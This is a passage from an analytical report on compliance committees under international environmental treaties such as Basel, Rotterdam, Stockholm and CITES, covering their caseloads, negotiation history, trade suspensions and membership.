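A committee that can start its own cases can use information from anyone. The Espoo committee opened a case about extending the life of Ukraine's Rivne nuclear plant after a Ukrainian environmental group wrote to it. It took up the UK's planned Hinkley Point C reactor after hearing from a German member of parliament and an Irish campaign group. Unlike the Aarhus Convention, the Espoo Convention has no formal way for the public to start a case, but a well-documented letter can have much the same effect. The committee still decides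 whether to act, and the letter-writer has no right to a ruling. It is also somewhat awkward for a committee to choose a case and then judge it, which may be why governments have been slow to let committees start their own cases.

### Basel's empty docket

At first, a Party could refer itself or another Party to the Basel committee, and the secretariat could refer a Party that had trouble with its annual report. In its report to the 2008 Conference of the Parties, the committee tried to explain why it had received no cases. According to the Basel Convention's account of its work, the committee blamed its inability to start cases itself, the public's inability to start them, the narrow limits on what the secretariat could refer, the lack of money for Parties in difficulty, and a poor understanding of its intention to help.

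The Parties responded by creating an implementation fund and telling the committee to deal with the shortage of cases. By its March 2011 meeting, the committee had ten cases, one from Oman, which referred itself, and nine from the secretariat. The committee also asked for the power to open cases itself, but the Parties instead expanded the secretariat's power to refer cases.

| Period | New self-referrals | New secretariat referrals |
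|---|---|---|
| October 2003 to mid-2008 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2008 to March 2011 | 1 | 9 |
| March 2011 to October 2018 | At most a few | 4 |

The burst of cases in the middle row came before the Parties widened the trigger in October 2011. The secretariat could refer Parties over their annual reports from the start, but it became more willing to do so. The new fund is a likely reason. When the committee has no money, referring a poor country only publicizes its failure to comply. Once the committee can pay for an inventory of the country's waste, the referral looks more like an application for help.

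The fund pays for activities in action plans that the committee has approved. Colombia, the European Union, Japan, Norway and Switzerland have contributed, and nine countries have received support: Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Oman, Eswatini and Togo. Of the recipients that had come before the committee by 2011, most had not volunteered. A Party that waits for the secretariat to refer it can get the same money as one that comes forward. The fund therefore gives governments a reason to cooperate once they have a case, but only a weak reason to start one.

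By October 2018 the committee had resolved 11 of the secretariat's 13 referrals. Its more recent cases have moved slowly. In November 2022 it had 14 open cases and planned to discuss only eight, because it had less time than usual before the next Conference. According to the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) Conventions' *Basel Convention Compliance Mechanism supports countries’ efforts to develop stronger national legislation* (2024), the committee met in June 2024 with 13 Parties in difficulty, including Chad, Gabon, Sudan and Syria, and closed the cases of the Cook Islands and Nauru. Both countries had been on the 2022 list.

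### Cartagena's turn to reports

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 deals with trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds that can grow and spread. An exporter must usually get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. Under the compliance committee's 2004 rules, a Party could refer itself to the committee or complain about another Party whose conduct affected it. The committee received no cases of either kind in its first ten years.

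Complaints between Parties were never very likely. A country may need laboratory tests to discover that a shipment contained an unapproved organism. The United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest exporters of genetically modified crops, have not joined the Protocol, so an importer could not bring a case against them. Countries also had little to gain from referring themselves. The GEF pays for biosafety work in developing countries but, unlike with Russia's ozone money, it did not require a country to go through the committee first.

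In 2010 the Parties let the committee act when a country failed to send its national report or when the report showed it was in difficulty. The committee then turned largely to checking reports. At its ninth meeting, in 2012, it looked at how many Parties had reported, how many had skipped questions about their legal duties, and which had never reported, according to its report to the Parties that year (published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty). Members warned that the committee and the secretariat might not have the resources to handle more cases.

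The worry is reasonable even for a committee without a caseload, because a meeting of a few days can compare reporting rates for every Party but would be overwhelmed if even 20 governments needed individual help. The agenda of the fourteenth meeting, held after the Parties' conference of December 2016, still included reporting and the advice that Parties give to the GEF. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Parties had changed the committee's recommendation on funding but kept most of its spirit. So the committee had some influence on where money went in general, but none over an individual country's grant.

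### Air pollution: cases that follow deadlines

The air-pollution committee, created in 1997, received several self-referrals in its early years, but these later became less frequent. Slovenia referred itself in 2000 over sulphur limits at a power station, and Norway, Finland, Italy and Sweden followed within about two years over volatile organic compounds. In 2002 the secretariat referred several more countries, including Greece, Ireland and Spain, over nitrogen oxides. Spain's case stayed open for years.

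The slowdown ended when new targets came due. A protocol signed in Gothenburg in 1999 set national emission ceilings for 2010, and after that date the secretariat referred countries including Denmark and Spain for emitting too much ammonia, most of which comes from livestock manure and fertiliser. The caseload rose and fell with the treaty's deadlines, but governments became less likely to report themselves.

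Some potential cases also disappeared because the Parties decided in 2012 to let a country adjust its emissions figures if scientists had found a new source, or revised the estimate for an old one, after the country accepted its ceiling. A government that exceeded its ceiling only because the science had changed could then apply for an adjustment and avoid the committee. The Montreal Protocol's baseline revisions work similarly, and both raise doubt about how much of the improvement is real.

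### Why so few?

The Basel Convention's reporting record rules out compliance by Parties as the reason its committee receives few cases. The figures below come from the Convention's *Graphical representation* of annual reports received by April 2015.

| Reports for | Parties | Reports received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 133 | 96 | 72% |
| 2001 | 148 | 108 | 73% |
| 2005 | 165 | 98 | 59% |
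| 2009 | 171 | 94 | 55% |
| 2012 | 178 | 84 | 47% |
| 2013 | 180 | 68 | 38% |

The last row exaggerates the fall, because reports for 2013 had been due only four months earlier and many arrive late. The earlier rows don't have that problem. For each year from 2003 to 2007, between 54 and 69 Parties had still not reported by 2015. The committee had no cases in those years, although the secretariat could have started one for this breach.

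Many of the reports that did arrive were incomplete. IISD (2012) noted the committee's finding that no Party had met its reporting duty for both 2009 and 2010. Of the reports due for 2014, 14 per cent were complete, and 8 per cent were both complete and on time. These shares are so low that many rich countries must also have fallen short, yet the 13 Parties that the committee met in 2024 were all developing countries. The committee's caseload therefore reflects which governments the secretariat thought it could help, and is poor evidence of which were in breach.

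Reporting is an imperfect measure of compliance with the treaty's main duties, because a government could control its waste shipments well and still neglect its reports. But without the reports nobody can check its shipments, and the committee's study of illegal traffic found problems with electronic waste, old vehicles and plastic.

Weak triggers explain part of the gap. Letting the public start cases would probably have brought in some about dumped waste, judging by Aarhus and the letters to the Espoo committee. But for missing reports, the trigger's wording was adequate and the secretariat rarely used it. In June 2018, 75 Parties had still not reported for 2014 and 81 had not reported for 2015, yet by that October the secretariat had made only 13 referrals in total. The Parties pointed out how many more it could make.

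The committee could not have handled seventy-five cases. The Basel Convention's *Reports* show that it met for two days in 2012, when its chair asked for a third day, and that its 2013 meeting went ahead only because Japan paid for it and France hosted it. In 2024 it needed six days in Geneva and five online, when it had 13 Parties to meet. At that pace, that many cases would have taken years. A secretariat that knows this has good reason to refer only a few countries, whatever it thinks about neutrality.

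The lack of any reward also matters, though less than one might expect. Money did bring cases to Basel's committee, but mainly by making the secretariat willing to refer countries. The lack of a penalty may be just as important, because a government that risks nothing by staying silent has no need to seek the committee's protection. In 2011 the Parties listed the causes of poor reporting as a shortage of staff and training, doubts about the usefulness of the information, and "a lack of consequences".

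In 2025 the Basel Parties adopted a decision under which a country that sent no report for five years could be excluded from the Conference's decisions, and within days about 30 governments and regional groups objected to such "punitive measures" (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). The Council of the European Union (2025) described the outcome as a mandate for stronger measures, but the committee's tasks for 2026–2027 are more cautious. It is to review what measures "may be required" in such cases and report to the next Conference (Basel Convention, *National reporting*).

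The remaining explanation is that committees rely on general reviews instead of cases. Since 2011 the Basel committee has been responsible for classifying every Party's reporting and publishing the results by name. The Paris committee's members cannot agree to do this even for governments that ignore their letters. If these reviews were an adequate substitute for cases, reporting should have improved. The share of reports that were complete rose from 9 per cent for 2006 to 18 per cent for 2015, but the share of Parties that reported at all did not rise. In 2019 the Parties noted with concern that it seemed no better than in 2009. Reviews and guidance probably helped officials who were already filling in the form but did little to reach governments where nobody was doing so.

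Parties have since made some progress. In 2024 the committee found that they had met one of their reporting targets for the first time. The papers for its June 2026 meeting included draft classifications for 2022 and 2023, along with documents on illegal traffic, national laws and out-of-date contact details (Basel Convention, 2026).

The Cartagena committee's record suggests, like Basel's but on a smaller scale, that a lack of cases does not show good compliance, since some Parties had never sent a report in the years when it received no cases. Of the three committees, only the air-pollution committee may have had periods with few cases partly because Parties were complying. Its Parties measure emissions every year against fixed limits, the secretariat can see which Parties exceed them, and cases returned when the limits tightened.

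## Why did the Rotterdam and Stockholm chemicals conventions take so long to create a compliance committee?

While the Basel committee waited for its first case, the Parties to two related treaties were still arguing over what kind of committee to have. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires governments to decide whether to accept imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and exporting countries must respect those decisions. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 requires governments to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants such as DDT and PCBs, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly and can travel long distances.

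Both treaties took effect in 2004 without a compliance procedure. Article 17 of each requires the Conference of the Parties to develop one "as soon as practicable". Rotterdam's Parties took until 2019 and Stockholm's until 2023.

The delay owed a lot to the Conferences' practice of deciding matters of substance by consensus, which let a single government block a proposal. Rotterdam's draft rules of procedure would have allowed a two-thirds vote, but the Parties had put that sentence in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (2008), a campaign group, described the brackets as a temporary measure. Latin American and Caribbean governments nevertheless wanted to keep them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2008* (2008). The following May, the president of the Stockholm Conference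 proposed removing the brackets from its version of the rule, but Chile, Australia, India and Argentina objected.

These governments may have welcomed a compliance committee and still wanted a veto over other decisions, such as the listing of a pesticide that their farmers used.

### Talks that kept starting again

The Parties to the Rotterdam Convention first met in September 2004. A year later they forwarded a draft on compliance to their next meeting, with the unresolved text in brackets, but they failed to agree on it there. They failed again in 2008, when Bakary Kante of UNEP told them that a compliance mechanism was long overdue.

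The Stockholm Convention's first Conference, in May 2005, was supposed to adopt a compliance mechanism, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). By 2009 the negotiators had tied compliance to whether nine chemicals would be added to the treaty and how much money and technical help developing countries would receive. Developing countries said there was no point in adding chemicals while rich countries failed to provide the money they owed, according to the Indian Chemical Council's *Chaotic Climax at Stockholm Convention* (2009). At the end of that year's Conference, delegates agreed on the chemicals and the money but postponed compliance to the next Conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 May 2009* (2009). Apparently no delegation wanted a committee enough to hold up the rest of the package.

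Six years later, the entire Stockholm draft was still in brackets. When the parties attached it to decision SC-7/26, they had not even agreed whether the title should refer to "compliance" or "non-compliance".

### What the governments disagreed about

The 2015 draft let a Party refer itself to the committee or complain about another Party whose difficulties complying affected it. Neither of these triggers had its own brackets, which mark disputed text. The negotiators disagreed about the secretariat's role. One version allowed the secretariat to refer a Party whose reports suggested a problem, if 90 days of consultation had not solved it. Other versions had the committee act on information from the secretariat or examine national reports itself. Judging by the Basel committee's caseload, a secretariat trigger was the most likely to be used.

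The parties also disagreed about how far the measures could go. The strongest option in the Stockholm draft was to suspend a Party's rights, including those to technical and financial assistance, which would have taken help away from the countries most likely to need it. In the Rotterdam talks, Thailand, Brazil, Canada, Iran, Colombia and China asked for a facilitative, non-punitive mechanism, but they didn't agree on what counted as punishment. Iran objected even to letters of concern and said that making a case public could damage a country's reputation. Colombia and Argentina replied that the mechanism was not punitive, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 April* (2019).

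Money was harder to settle under the Stockholm Convention because, under Article 13, how well developing countries carry out their duties depends on whether developed countries provide the promised finance and technology. Some bracketed proposals in the draft went much further. One would have required the committee to certify, before going ahead with a case, that the Party had received the support it was due. Another would have required developed countries to create a US$1 billion fund. The draft does not name the governments behind these proposals.

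Linking compliance to aid was reasonable, but governments rarely agree that aid has been sufficient, so a rule requiring certification of sufficient aid could have blocked almost any case against a developing country. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which had no financial mechanism of its own, several African governments asked for technical and financial help, and India said that capacity building and compliance went "hand-in-hand".

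Finally, the negotiators had to decide how the committee itself would vote. One version of the Stockholm draft required consensus, while another allowed a three-quarters majority as a last resort, with at least nine of the 15 members in favour. A member from the country concerned could not take part in the recommendation, but under a consensus rule a member from a friendly country could still have blocked it.

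### Rotterdam votes

By 2017 only a handful of governments were blocking a Rotterdam compliance committee. Switzerland then proposed putting the compliance procedure into a new annex to the treaty, using text that most Parties had accepted in 2015. The plan was public well before the vote. The Council of the European Union (2019) had attached a draft of the annex to a decision of 20 December 2018.

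The annex solved the voting problem because the Convention lets three-quarters of the Parties present and voting adopt a new annex if they cannot reach consensus. A new annex then binds every Party that does not reject it in writing within a year, whereas an ordinary amendment binds only the Parties that ratify it. The Basel Parties had adopted an amendment in 1995 to ban hazardous waste exports from richer to poorer countries, and in May 2019 it still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

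On 8 May 2019 the Conference's president, Osvaldo Álvarez-Pérez of Chile, asked whether anyone objected to the compliance text negotiated in 2015. Iran objected. Álvarez-Pérez then offered the "package deal" from the same year, and Iran objected again, with support from Syria. Switzerland said that all efforts at consensus had failed and called for a vote on the annex. Russia joined Iran in opposing it, China warned that it could undermine the Convention's integrity, and Iraq asked for more time.

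The president wanted to wait until the next day, after the Conference had checked the delegates' credentials, but a majority insisted on voting at once. The Conference adopted the annex by 120 votes to 6. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 8 May 2019* (2019) calls this the Conference's first vote in the Convention's 20-year history. With 126 governments voting, the opponents would have needed 32 votes to block the annex.

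Brazil, China and Russia complained about the procedure and said it should not set a precedent. Pakistan asked what would happen if delegations without credentials had voted. The Gambia answered that the margin was too large for their votes to have changed the result, which seems right.

The annex took effect on 6 November 2020 for every Party except China, Iran, Russia and Syria, according to the United Nations' *Annex VII of the Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2020). With the opt-out, these four could no longer block a committee for the others, but they were also free from its scrutiny. China's absence matters most because it is one of the world's largest pesticide exporters and the treaty depends on exporters respecting other countries' import decisions. On the day of the vote, some delegates worried that they had created compliance "for some, but not all",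 in the words of Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 May 2019* (2019).

The same method would not work for every dispute. In 2023, 14 governments sponsored another new annex, this time to get around vetoes on listing chemicals. Twenty governments spoke against it, and many of them said it would undermine consensus. The compliance annex, by contrast, had few opponents, and they could easily stay out of it.

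The Rotterdam committee first met on 16–18 November 2022, more than 18 years after the treaty took effect. It asked the secretariat to write to Parties that had never said whether they would accept imports of any of the listed chemicals, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Exports and imports of chemicals listed in Annex III* (2024). At its fourth meeting, in June 2026, it was still following up with Parties that had sent no import decisions or had not named a national authority.

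Most of the committee's other work consists of general reviews. It invited all Parties to answer questions about their difficulties by 31 March 2026, and it monitors the laws they pass to carry out the treaty. BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026) reports that more Parties are sending the texts of their laws. That is useful, but apart from the Barbados case, the committee has hardly begun to deal with individual countries.

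### Stockholm settles

The Parties to the Stockholm Convention adopted compliance procedures on 11 May 2023, after what co-chair Sam Adu-Kumi of Ghana described as long and intense discussions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 May 2023* (2023) quotes a veteran of the talks saying "making everyone equally unhappy sometimes works". The Rotterdam vote may also have helped, because reluctant governments had seen that the others might go ahead without them. China, which had opted out of the Rotterdam annex, was among the governments that offered congratulations.

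The table compares the 2015 draft with the final text in the Stockholm Convention's *Mandate* and with Rotterdam's annex, as published in the Canada Treaty Series' *Annex VII of the Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2023).

| Disputed point | Stockholm options, 2015 | Stockholm, 2023 | Rotterdam, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a problem found in a Party's reports or other filings? | Secretariat or committee | Committee | Committee, for certain duties only |
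| How does the committee decide if consensus fails? | Three-quarters majority, or no decision | Four-fifths of all members | Four-fifths of those voting, and at least eight members |
| What is the harshest measure listed? | Suspension of treaty rights | Statement of concern | Making the case public |
| Must aid come first? | Possibly, with a US$1 billion fund | No | No |

Developing countries did not get the fund or the certification rule, but they did get a committee that must consider all the treaty's obligations, including those on finance and technical assistance. It could therefore ask whether a rich country has paid its share, as well as whether a poor one has filed its report. The governments that wanted stronger measures kept only the statement of concern. The negotiators also postponed part of the argument about voting by requiring the committee to advise a later Conference on whether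 to review how it makes decisions.

The Conference elected the committee's first members in 2025 but made no decision on those from Eastern Europe, according to the Stockholm Convention. The committee met online on 24–26 November 2025 and again on 16–19 June 2026. At the second meeting it reviewed how the Parties were doing on reports, national plans, laws and aid. It also identified 23 of the 186 Parties as having unresolved questions about naming their official contacts for the treaty, and offered to help. It planned a third meeting for October 2026 to finish its recommendations for the Conference in April 2027.

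### Committees written into the treaty

The Minamata Convention on mercury, adopted in 2013, avoided this delay. Its Article 15 creates an implementation and compliance committee of 15 members, specifies how cases reach it and allows a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The Parties only had to elect the members at their first Conference and approve the committee's rules of procedure at a later one.

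| Treaty | Took effect | Parties agreed on a committee | Committee first met | Wait after taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | February 2004 | May 2019 | November 2022 | 18 years 9 months |
| Stockholm | May 2004 | May 2023 | November 2025 | 21 years 6 months |
| Minamata | August 2017 | 2013, in the treaty | May 2018 | 9 months |

The text of the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, also creates a committee. Article 55 makes it non-punitive, like the Paris committee, but leaves its working rules to the first Conference of the Parties. The agreement took effect on 17 January 2026, and the Conference is due within a year of then. The committee's existence is therefore settled, although governments can still argue about how it will work.

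The Rotterdam and Stockholm Parties discussed compliance when their treaties were already in force, so a reluctant government could block a committee without giving up anything. Governments also argued about compliance in the Minamata talks, but they did not have a treaty yet, and a government that refused every compromise risked losing the parts of the deal it wanted. When decisions need consensus, leaving a compliance clause for later gives every reluctant Party a veto.

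Rotterdam and Stockholm had at least one determined opponent or an unresolved dispute about money, and their Parties had no agreed way to outvote a minority on an ordinary decision. A veto causes delay only if a government uses it. The Montreal Protocol also left its procedure for later, but few governments cared enough about the drafting to hold it up. The Cartagena Protocol's Parties created their committee in 2004, the year after that treaty took effect.

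Waiting can also be justified, because insisting on compliance terms early can keep states out of a treaty. In 2008 the United States and Russia, neither yet a Party to the Rotterdam Convention, said that abandoning consensus might jeopardize their ratification. They were talking about votes on listing chemicals, but a government could easily have the same concern about a compliance committee. Russia later joined while the consensus rule was still in place, then opted out of the annex. The United States was still attending as an observer in 2023.

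The Minamata Convention's membership suggests that a built-in committee need not deter governments. The United States joined in 2013, and China and Iran, which both rejected Rotterdam's committee, had joined by 2017. But they risked little by joining, because no government can bring a complaint against another under Minamata. Its committee can take up a Party's own request for help, problems in national reports and questions from the Conference. A stronger committee might well have kept some of these governments out. Rotterdam and Stockholm do allow complaints against other governments, but governments hardly ever make them under any treaty, so the Parties gained little practical benefit from the extra years of negotiation.

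## What can a committee do to a state that does not comply?

The Stockholm Convention's committee can at most issue a statement of concern. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), governments can ask every other Party to stop trading wildlife with the country at fault. In most treaties, the strongest measure available falls between these two.

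The mildest responses are advice, help applying for funding, an action plan and a request for extra progress reports. A finding of non-compliance is harsher because it puts the breach on record, and a caution also warns that stronger measures may follow. Under those stronger measures, a Party may lose its place on the treaty's bodies, its vote, its access to a fund or its right to trade.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken*, which the Montreal Protocol's Parties drew up in 1992, has three entries. Entry A is assistance, including money, training, technology and help with collecting data. Entry B is "issuing cautions". Entry C is suspending "specific rights and privileges", with or without a time limit. Examples include those concerning production, consumption, trade, funding and "industrial rationalization", which lets one Party transfer part of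 its production allowance to another so that factories can merge.

Because the list is only indicative, the Parties can choose other measures and need not work through it in order. But entry C requires them to respect the general law on suspending treaties. Read strictly, that law allows suspension only if there has been a material breach and all the other Parties agree. The Parties first used entry C in November 2025, against North Korea, 33 years after adopting the list.

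| Treaty | Help or action plan | Caution or public statement | Suspension of rights or trade | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a recommendation | About 35 countries under suspension in late 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many cautions, 1 suspension |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 7 countries lost trading rights, 1 deduction from a future budget |
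| Aarhus Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes | More than 90 findings by March 2025, some of them favourable, and 1 suspension |
| Basel Convention | Yes | Yes | No | Funding for 9 countries |
| Rotterdam Convention | Yes | Yes | No | 1 individual case |
| Stockholm Convention | Yes | Yes | No | Offers of help to 23 Parties |
| Paris Agreement | Yes | No | No | 2 missing documents recorded in 2023, 4 consultations in 2025 |

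### Who decides

Committees can usually give advice and agree on plans themselves, while the Conference of the Parties decides on cautions and anything harsher. The book chapter *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* notes that Conferences make the final decision in most cases. It argues that the newer procedures are legitimate because they are facilitative and exclude any far-reaching suspension of a Party's rights. Kyoto's enforcement branch was the main exception, since it could suspend trading rights on its own authority.

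The delay between a committee's recommendation and the Parties' decision depends largely on how often the Parties meet. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, so the delay is rarely long. The Parties to the Aarhus Convention meet every four years, and the suspension of Belarus took effect more than four and a half years after the committee's finding.

A Conference of the Parties also tends to soften what a committee proposes. Its members are governments that may need the accused country's vote on another matter, or may expect to be accused themselves. If they decide by consensus, the accused country can object to its own penalty. The Montreal Protocol's Parties overrode Russia's objections in 1995, but the Aarhus Convention's Parties twice postponed decisions on findings against the EU. A committee that expects such resistance may propose a milder measure.

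There is still a good argument for leaving the decision to governments. A committee has no customs officers, so a trade suspension works only if other governments apply it, and they are more likely to do so if they helped decide on it.

### How CITES suspends trade

CITES took effect in 1975, has 185 Parties and covers more than 40,900 species. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026), about 97 per cent of these are in Appendix II, which allows commercial trade under permit. Before issuing a permit, the exporting government must be satisfied that the trade will not harm the species in the wild. Importers have little besides these permits to rely on, even if the government issues them carelessly or corruptly.

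CITES has no compliance committee. Article XIII lets the secretariat raise a problem with a Party and lets the Conference "make whatever recommendations it deems appropriate", and the Parties built their whole compliance system on those words. John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, traces the first recommendations to suspend trade to the fifth Conference, in 1985. The Parties adopted written procedures only in 2007. Those procedures, in *Resolution Conf. 14.3*, prescribe a "supportive and non-adversarial approach", wording similar to the Paris Agreement's.

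A case usually begins with the secretariat, which checks each country's trade reports and wildlife laws and can visit if the government invites it. It takes unresolved problems to the Standing Committee, a group of governments that oversees the treaty between Conferences. Most of the committee's members represent regions. The committee can request special reports or an action plan. As a last resort, it can recommend that all Parties suspend trade with the country in particular species or in every species the treaty covers.

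If a suspension is for inadequate legislation, a CITES rule delays it for 60 days. The government can avoid the suspension by adopting the necessary measures in that time or taking "significant and substantive steps" towards them. Otherwise the secretariat notifies all Parties and asks them to alert their customs officers.

CITES does not oblige importing countries to follow a recommendation to suspend trade, but some enforce it strictly. When a suspension of Mexico's trade in CITES species ended, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told importers in *Commercial trade in CITES species with Mexico resumes* that Mexican shipments no longer faced enforcement action.

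About 35 countries were under a CITES trade suspension at the start of 2026. The Congressional Research Service counts 36 in November 2025 and 35 in December. Most suspensions covered only certain species, but 12 countries faced one in November that covered every listed species. It applied to all trade for Afghanistan, Djibouti and Grenada, and only to commercial trade for the other nine, including Libya and Somalia. The total may have changed since, because Oman came off the list in May 2026 and the Standing Committee had compliance on its agenda again on 2–6 November, according to Geneva Environment Network's *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee*.

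Even CITES uses its strongest measure, a full trade suspension, sparingly. In November 2025, 65 Parties had laws that did not meet the treaty's minimum requirements, more than five times the number under a full suspension.

### Oman's way out

CITES requires every Party to have laws that designate responsible authorities, prohibit illegal trade, punish it and allow officials to confiscate the goods. In February 2024 the secretariat announced that the Standing Committee had recommended suspending all commercial trade with Oman, whose laws did not meet these requirements.

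A year later Oman asked the committee to lift the suspension (CITES, *Request by the Sultanate of Oman to lift the suspension*, 2025). At the meeting, Kuwait called for a vote on the request and Brazil supported the call (CITES, *Summary*, 2025), but the suspension remained in force. It ended after 27 months, on 6 May 2026, once Oman had adopted another legal instrument and the secretariat had concluded that its legislation met the requirements (CITES, *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade*, 2026).

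Oman's government asked for the trade suspension to be lifted, and trade resumed only when it supplied the missing law. This sequence suggests that the suspension helped push Oman to complete its laws, though Oman might have completed them anyway.

Comoros joined CITES in 1995 and still had no adequate legislation 30 years later. In February 2025 the Standing Committee gave it the usual 60 days to respond. The secretariat received no answer, and the suspension of commercial trade began on 1 May, according to CITES's *Recommendation to suspend commercial trade* (2025). The suspension was still in place that November.

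In March 2023 CITES judged Mexico's plan to protect the totoaba inadequate and recommended suspending all of the country's commercial trade in listed species, Reuters reported. The totoaba is a fish whose bladder fetches high prices in Asia, and illegal fishing for it has nearly wiped out the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise. Mexico revised the plan with the secretariat's help, added clear timetables and regained its trading rights the following month. The suspension quickly produced a better plan, but a better plan falls far short of stopping the illegal fishing.

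### Do suspensions change what happens to wildlife?

Scanlon, who used to run the CITES secretariat, believes that the CITES process has advanced implementation "much faster than would otherwise have been the case", partly because governments take the threat of sanctions seriously. He knows the system well, but his former role may bias him in its favour, and he offers no comparison with countries that escaped suspension. He also calls the process inconsistent and says that the Standing Committee increasingly skips the milder steps.

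Cambodia's case gives some idea of what happens without a suspension. In November 2025 the secretariat set targets for Cambodia's farms, which export long-tailed macaques for medical research and which critics accuse of passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. Almost a year later the secretariat reported little progress and said that it "cannot confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption" (Flynn, 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). A year is a short time, though, and Oman took more than two years with a suspension in force.

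India avoided a trade suspension. After a mission to the country, the CITES secretariat proposed temporarily suspending imports of endangered species to India. India replied that nobody had shown any non-compliance, and the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Kuwait and Kenya, among others, called the proposal premature. *CITES withdraws recommendation to suspend trade of endangered species to India* (Mongabay India, 2025) reports that CITES then withdrew it. India may have been right on the facts, but Comoros could hardly have gathered so many supporters.

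The most discouraging evidence concerns smuggling. Sarah Foster and colleagues asked traders in Hong Kong where their dried seahorses came from, and estimated in *Global seahorse trade defies export bans under CITES action and national legislation* (2019) that 95 per cent came from countries with export bans. Some of those bans followed CITES action and others were national laws, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of suspensions alone. But it suggests that a suspension can get a government to pass a law without doing much to stop smuggling.

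### Something to withhold

A treaty can take away only the benefits it provides. CITES and the Montreal Protocol control access to markets. The ozone funds and Basel's smaller fund provide money, and Kyoto created units that countries could sell. The Paris committee has none of these to take away. The Aarhus Convention offers governments little beyond seats and offices in its own bodies.

Committees have a better record where states had something to lose. The countries that could not sell their spare Kyoto units fixed their emissions reporting within a year, and Mauritania sent its ozone data once its funding was at risk. By contrast, most of the Aarhus committee's early rulings on access to courts led to no progress.

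These comparisons make the treaties with penalties look more effective than they are, because those treaties also required easier changes. Fixing an emissions inventory is simpler than changing who may sue the government, and a threat to Bulgaria's trade might not have opened its courts to environmental groups any sooner.

The benefit also has to matter to the country. North Korea probably lost little when the Parties suspended its HCFC trade, and some countries on the CITES list probably lose little too, because they export hardly any wildlife legally.

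One advantage of CITES over Kyoto is that its penalty can serve the treaty's purpose even if the government never reforms. If nobody can tell whether a country's exports are endangering a species, stopping them at least removes any danger from legal trade. Suspending a country from emissions trading does not in itself reduce its emissions.

A good compliance record is also hard to trust because governments choose which treaties to join, and they accept harsh penalties most readily for duties they already expect to meet. Political scientists have argued over how much this matters for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had made the promise imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that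 much of the difference came from the kind of government that signed up. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found that signing reduced restrictions.

CITES allows this kind of selection species by species. A Party can enter a "reservation" when the others list a species, and it is then treated as a non-member for trade in that species. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan had 32 reservations in May 2025, Iceland 23 and Norway 11, all for marine species. All three countries have large fishing industries and have hunted whales. Because they exempted themselves first, we cannot learn much about how they would treat these species if the treaty's rules and the threat of suspension applied.

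Kyoto's Parties also chose which commitments to accept, and several declined targets for the second period. High compliance with treaties that have penalties is therefore weak evidence that the penalties work. Oman's case is better evidence, because its government was already bound, was in breach, and changed its law while under suspension.

### Would penalties drive states away?

Canada left Kyoto before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its target, and Belarus left Aarhus after its suspension. Scanlon fears that governments that see the CITES process as hostile will withdraw more quietly, by no longer inviting the secretariat to visit. He also expects more resistance as the treaty covers more valuable goods, such as timber and sharks. Governments have threatened to challenge suspensions at the World Trade Organization, though none had done so by early 2024.

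Yet CITES has the harshest system and has kept almost every country as a member. The United Arab Emirates, an early target of a suspension, left in 1988 and rejoined in 1990. Leaving brings an exporter little relief, because CITES Parties must still demand comparable documents for wildlife from non-members. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members has a similar effect. Canada and Belarus faced no such trade restrictions when they left, and Canada also escaped an expensive obligation. Penalties are therefore most likely to drive a state out when membership is burdensome and leaving has few consequences.

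A committee without penalties keeps its members more easily, but a government that has decided not to comply can ignore it. Some of the twelve Parties that never answered the Paris committee may have done that. A penalty does not guarantee an answer either, since Comoros stayed silent even though it risked losing its wildlife trade. But the other CITES Parties could stop accepting permits from Comoros without waiting for it to answer.

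## Who sits on the committees, and how much of their work is public?

Governments choose nearly everyone who sits on the compliance committees that judge them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the Parties elect ten countries as members, and each sends an official to represent it. The Kyoto, Paris and Aarhus committees consist of individuals who are supposed to use their own judgement.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris | Aarhus |
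|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 10 in each branch, plus alternates | 12, plus alternates | 9 |
| Whom they speak for | Their governments | Themselves | Themselves | Themselves |
| Who nominates them | Governments, by region | Governments, by region or bloc | Governments, by region or bloc | Governments and environmental groups |
| Regional shares | Balanced between regions | 1 from each of the five UN regions, 1 from small island states, 2 from developed and 2 from developing countries | 2 from each UN region, 1 from small island states, 1 from the least developed countries | No quota, but at most one person from any country |
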